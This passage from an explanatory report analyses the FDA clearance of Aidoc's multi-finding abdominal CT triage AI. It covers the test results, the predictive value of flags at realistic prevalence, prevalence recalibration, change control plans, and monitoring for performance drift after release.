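| Liver injury | 140 / 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) |
| Kidney injury | 140 / 140 | 98.6% (94.9–99.8) | 99.3% (96.1–100) |
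| Pelvic fracture | 143 / 137 | 96.5% (92.0–98.9) | 96.4% (91.7–98.8) |

Aidoc's announcement gives a mean sensitivity of 97% and a mean specificity of 98%, which match the averages of the table's columns (97.1% and 97.6%) after rounding. These means cover only the 11 new findings. One of the three older findings is aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage* (2025), a copy of FDA data, lists a sensitivity of 92.7% and a specificity of 92.8% for detecting it.

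### What a flag means in a real queue

Half the scans in the study had the finding being tested. Any given finding is less common in hospital scans, and the rarer it is, the smaller the share of flagged scans that have it. The next table applies Aidoc's averages to 1,000 scans.

| Scans with the finding | True flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.1%) | 1 | 20 | 5% |
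| 10 (1%) | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 100 (10%) | 97 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 (50%) | 485 | 10 | 98% |

Aidoc's *The First Comprehensive Foundation Model AI for Abdomen CT* says high specificity means that a case at the top of the list "most likely belongs there". For a single finding, that is true only if more than about 2% of scans have it. Aidoc also recommends the system for outpatients, whose routine scans can wait in long backlogs. Urgent findings are probably rarer in outpatients, so a larger share of the flags would be false.

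The 33% is also less certain than it looks. It drops to 29% with the unrounded specificity of 97.6%, and sampling error matters more than rounding. For kidney injuries, the system raised one false flag on 140 scans, and the interval for specificity runs from 96.1% to 100%. If 1% of scans show a kidney injury, between 20% and 100% of the kidney-injury flags could be correct. Measuring a 2% false-positive rate to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 scans without the finding.

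False flags also add up across findings. The 11 false-positive rates sum to 27%, so a hospital that checked 100 scans for all 11 findings could expect about 27 false flags. The real number may be lower, because the study's negative scans included patients with other diseases, and those diseases may be easier to mistake for one of the findings than a healthy abdomen is.

Aidoc claims about a tenfold reduction in false alerts compared with the best single-condition tools. The FDA's summary contains no such comparison, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the table. Ten times the average false-positive rate would be 24%, which would fall short of the 80% specificity goal. The aortic dissection detector had a false-positive rate of 7.2%, about three times the new average. Aidoc may have counted alerts differently.

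Besides the default threshold, the system has four others for each finding, so hospitals can trade missed cases against false flags. For appendicitis, the most sensitive threshold catches 99.3% of cases but has a specificity of 88.5%. At a prevalence of 1%, only 8% of its flags would be correct, compared with 31% at the default threshold.

### Why a narrow use can be tested

Test results predict performance on future cases well only if the tested cases resemble them. Aidoc could arrange this because much about how the model is used is fixed. The input is a CT scan of an adult's chest, abdomen or pelvis, in slices 0.5 to 5 millimetres thick. The model is locked, so it does not keep learning after release. The questions, such as whether the scan shows appendicitis, also stay the same. Hospitals have large archives of such scans from which to build a test sample.

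A chatbot that answers any medical question has no comparable archive, because nobody can list the questions people will ask. As the lawsuits showed, a language model that applies one set of criteria to one collection of documents comes much closer to having one, as long as nobody rewrites its instructions.

The study's sample has a higher proportion of positive scans than real use does. Adding positives saved a great deal of labelling, since a random sample would need 14,000 scans to include 140 with a finding that 1% of patients have. It does not distort sensitivity or specificity as long as the positive and negative scans are each typical of those seen in practice. If clear-cut cases were more likely to enter the sample than subtle ones, the system will miss a larger share of cases in practice than it did in the study. Mistakes in the three radiologists' labels would also distort the figures.

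The evidence is thin for any single hospital or type of scanner. The scans came from four manufacturers' machines, with 47 to 111 scans per manufacturer for each finding. For large bowel obstruction, 58 scans came from Canon machines. If half of those showed an obstruction and the system caught all 29, we could still conclude only that its sensitivity on Canon machines was above about 90%, using the rule of three.

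Hospitals therefore have reason to test the system on their own scans, as the sepsis alarm's poor results at Michigan suggest. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) makes the same point in a letter to the FDA, reporting that many radiology practices find that AI models do not perform as expected on their patients.

### When an average error rate is enough

The pivotal study gives hospitals average error rates but no calibrated confidence for each patient. The averages may be enough for triage. Suppose 12 scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. If a flag moves the last scan to the front, its patient gets a result 110 minutes sooner, and the other 11 patients each wait ten minutes longer. If a third of flags are right, reaching one urgent patient early takes three flags on average and causes 33 ten-minute delays.

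A hospital can use those numbers to decide whether the alerts are worthwhile for its patients as a whole. The radiologist finds out which flags are false by looking at the scans, so nobody needs to know in advance. If the system misses a finding, the patient gains nothing, but a doctor still reads the scan in its normal turn, or slightly later if flagged scans go first.

This reasoning depends on radiologists reading unflagged scans as carefully as before. If they start to assume that unflagged scans are normal, they could overlook findings that the system missed. Aidoc tested the software without radiologists using it, so the study provides no evidence on how they respond to it. The study also didn't measure whether patients recovered better.

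The same error rates would be inadequate if the system acted alone. Suppose a hospital stopped having doctors read the scans that the system did not flag for appendicitis. At a prevalence of 1%, 100,000 scans would include 1,000 cases. The hospital would miss 21 of them at the measured sensitivity, and 61 at the lower end of the interval. More than 99.9% of the unflagged scans would still be free of appendicitis, but that figure is falsely reassuring, like a low elusion rate in document review. Before it stopped having doctors read these scans, the hospital would need a much larger test, and preferably a confidence score that identifies the doubtful ones.

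Treatment decisions also require more than an average. Suppose the system raises 300 flags, and 80 of the 100 with the highest scores are right, but only 20 of the other 200. A surgeon would want to know whether a patient's risk is 80% or 10%, and the average of 33% is wrong for both groups.

The hospital could turn the system's scores into probabilities by recalibrating them, but the study's scans would give badly inflated values unless it adjusted for prevalence:

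new odds = old odds × (odds of the finding in use ÷ odds of the finding in the sample)

Suppose half the scans in a sample are positive, but the prevalence in use is 1%. The odds of the finding fall from 1 to 1/99. For a scan whose score corresponds to a 90% probability in the sample, the odds fall from 9 to 9/99, which is a probability of about 8%. This adjustment relies on the label shift assumption, so the hospital would need its own labelled scans to check the result.

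### What ends the test's validity

The study's figures apply to one version of the model, on scans like those in the sample, for the findings Aidoc tested. A new version may make different mistakes even if it is better on average. Because all 11 detectors share a foundation model, one update can affect many findings at once, and Aidoc would have to repeat all 11 tests if it replaced the model.

A new type of scanner can change the images, and a new population can change both the prevalence and the appearance of a disease. The clearance covers only adults, so it provides no error rate for children. Outpatient scans might show earlier and fainter signs of disease than emergency department scans, which would lower both sensitivity and predictive value.

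In April 2026, the FDA defended the rule that a new finding needs a new test. Harrison.ai, another radiology AI company, had asked it to exempt several types of radiology software from review before sale under certain conditions. The FDA refused. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency said the data and labelling method for one finding may not suit another. The agency had also looked back at several years of successful applications for one type of software and found that it had put every one on hold at some point, partly because of problems with performance testing, although many of the companies had earlier authorisations.

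The petition also argued that radiologists would readily notice if such software got worse. The FDA answered that the patient's true condition may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. In breast screening, for instance, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. The FDA's objection is weaker for a pelvic fracture, which a radiologist can usually confirm on the scan, than for early loss of blood supply to the bowel.

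### Permission to change a model in advance

If every significant update needs a new application, companies may leave a flawed model in place. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which a company submits with its device for the FDA to review together. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe each planned change, explain how the company will develop and test it, and assess its effects. After authorisation, the company can make those changes without applying again.

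Suppose Aidoc wanted to retrain its appendicitis detector to raise fewer false flags. The plan would have to specify the data Aidoc would use and the result the new version must achieve on test scans not used in development. Aidoc would also have to check that the other detectors had not got worse. If the new version failed the test, Aidoc could not release it under the plan.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the FDA's examples. A company could plan to extend a tool for assessing skin lesions to more smartphones if their cameras meet a minimum standard, but it could not use the plan to add heat imaging or to offer the tool directly to patients. Changes must stay within the device's intended use, so a twelfth finding for Aidoc's system would almost certainly need a new application.

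Such a plan depends on how well its test detects a decline in performance. If Aidoc tried the old and new versions on separate samples of 140 positive scans, their sensitivities would have to differ by about 5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. A version that had lost 3 points could easily pass, and several such updates could add up to a serious decline. Running both versions on the same scans gives a more precise comparison, but the company would need to label new scans from time to time to avoid tuning the system to its test scans.

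Aidoc's 11-finding system has no change control plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The company can make minor changes under its own quality controls, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new application. The version in hospitals should therefore stay close to the one Aidoc tested, which makes the published error rates easier to rely on. The requirement also slows corrections if hospitals or their scanners change. RSNA warns that keeping models locked can therefore increase the risk to patients, and wants the FDA to make change control plans compulsory.

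### Monitoring after release

All makers of medical devices must report harmful events and keep a quality system, but these duties are poorly suited to finding a gradual loss of accuracy. If the system stops flagging some abscesses, those scans stay in the normal queue, and staff may never connect the delay with the software.

The FDA expects more from companies that have a change control plan. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the plan should describe how and how often the company will monitor real-world performance, what result will trigger action, and when the company will go back to an earlier version. The FDA's expectations for other AI devices are still unsettled. Its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is a draft marked "not for implementation", and the final version is on the B-list of the agency's publishing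 agenda.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how best to measure the performance of AI devices in use. It was particularly interested in ways to detect "performance drift", including changes in a device's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). Unlabelled data can reveal such changes, but someone has to check the scans to find out whether accuracy has fallen. Congress has also ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after release. RSNA calls the existing arrangements underdeveloped and wants both hospitals and companies to report problems directly to the FDA.

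In the meantime, a hospital can do much of this checking itself. Radiologists already read every scan, so their reports provide labels for both flagged and unflagged scans. If a hospital checks 100 flags for one finding and 33 are right, the interval for the predictive value is 25% to 43%. Sensitivity takes longer to estimate because, by Anglin's figures, estimating a sensitivity of 95% to within 5 points requires 93 positive cases, or about 9,300 scans at a prevalence of 1%.

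As with the sepsis alarm, a flag can affect the label, because it can make the radiologist look harder for that finding. A second radiologist could correct for this by rereading a random sample of scans without seeing the flags.

Generative AI would make such monitoring more important. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Katten (2026), a law firm, explains that companies may have to monitor both their product and the foundation model beneath it. This would matter most when another company supplies the model and can change it. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Patients would then depend more on labels that hospitals collect while the device is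 in use.
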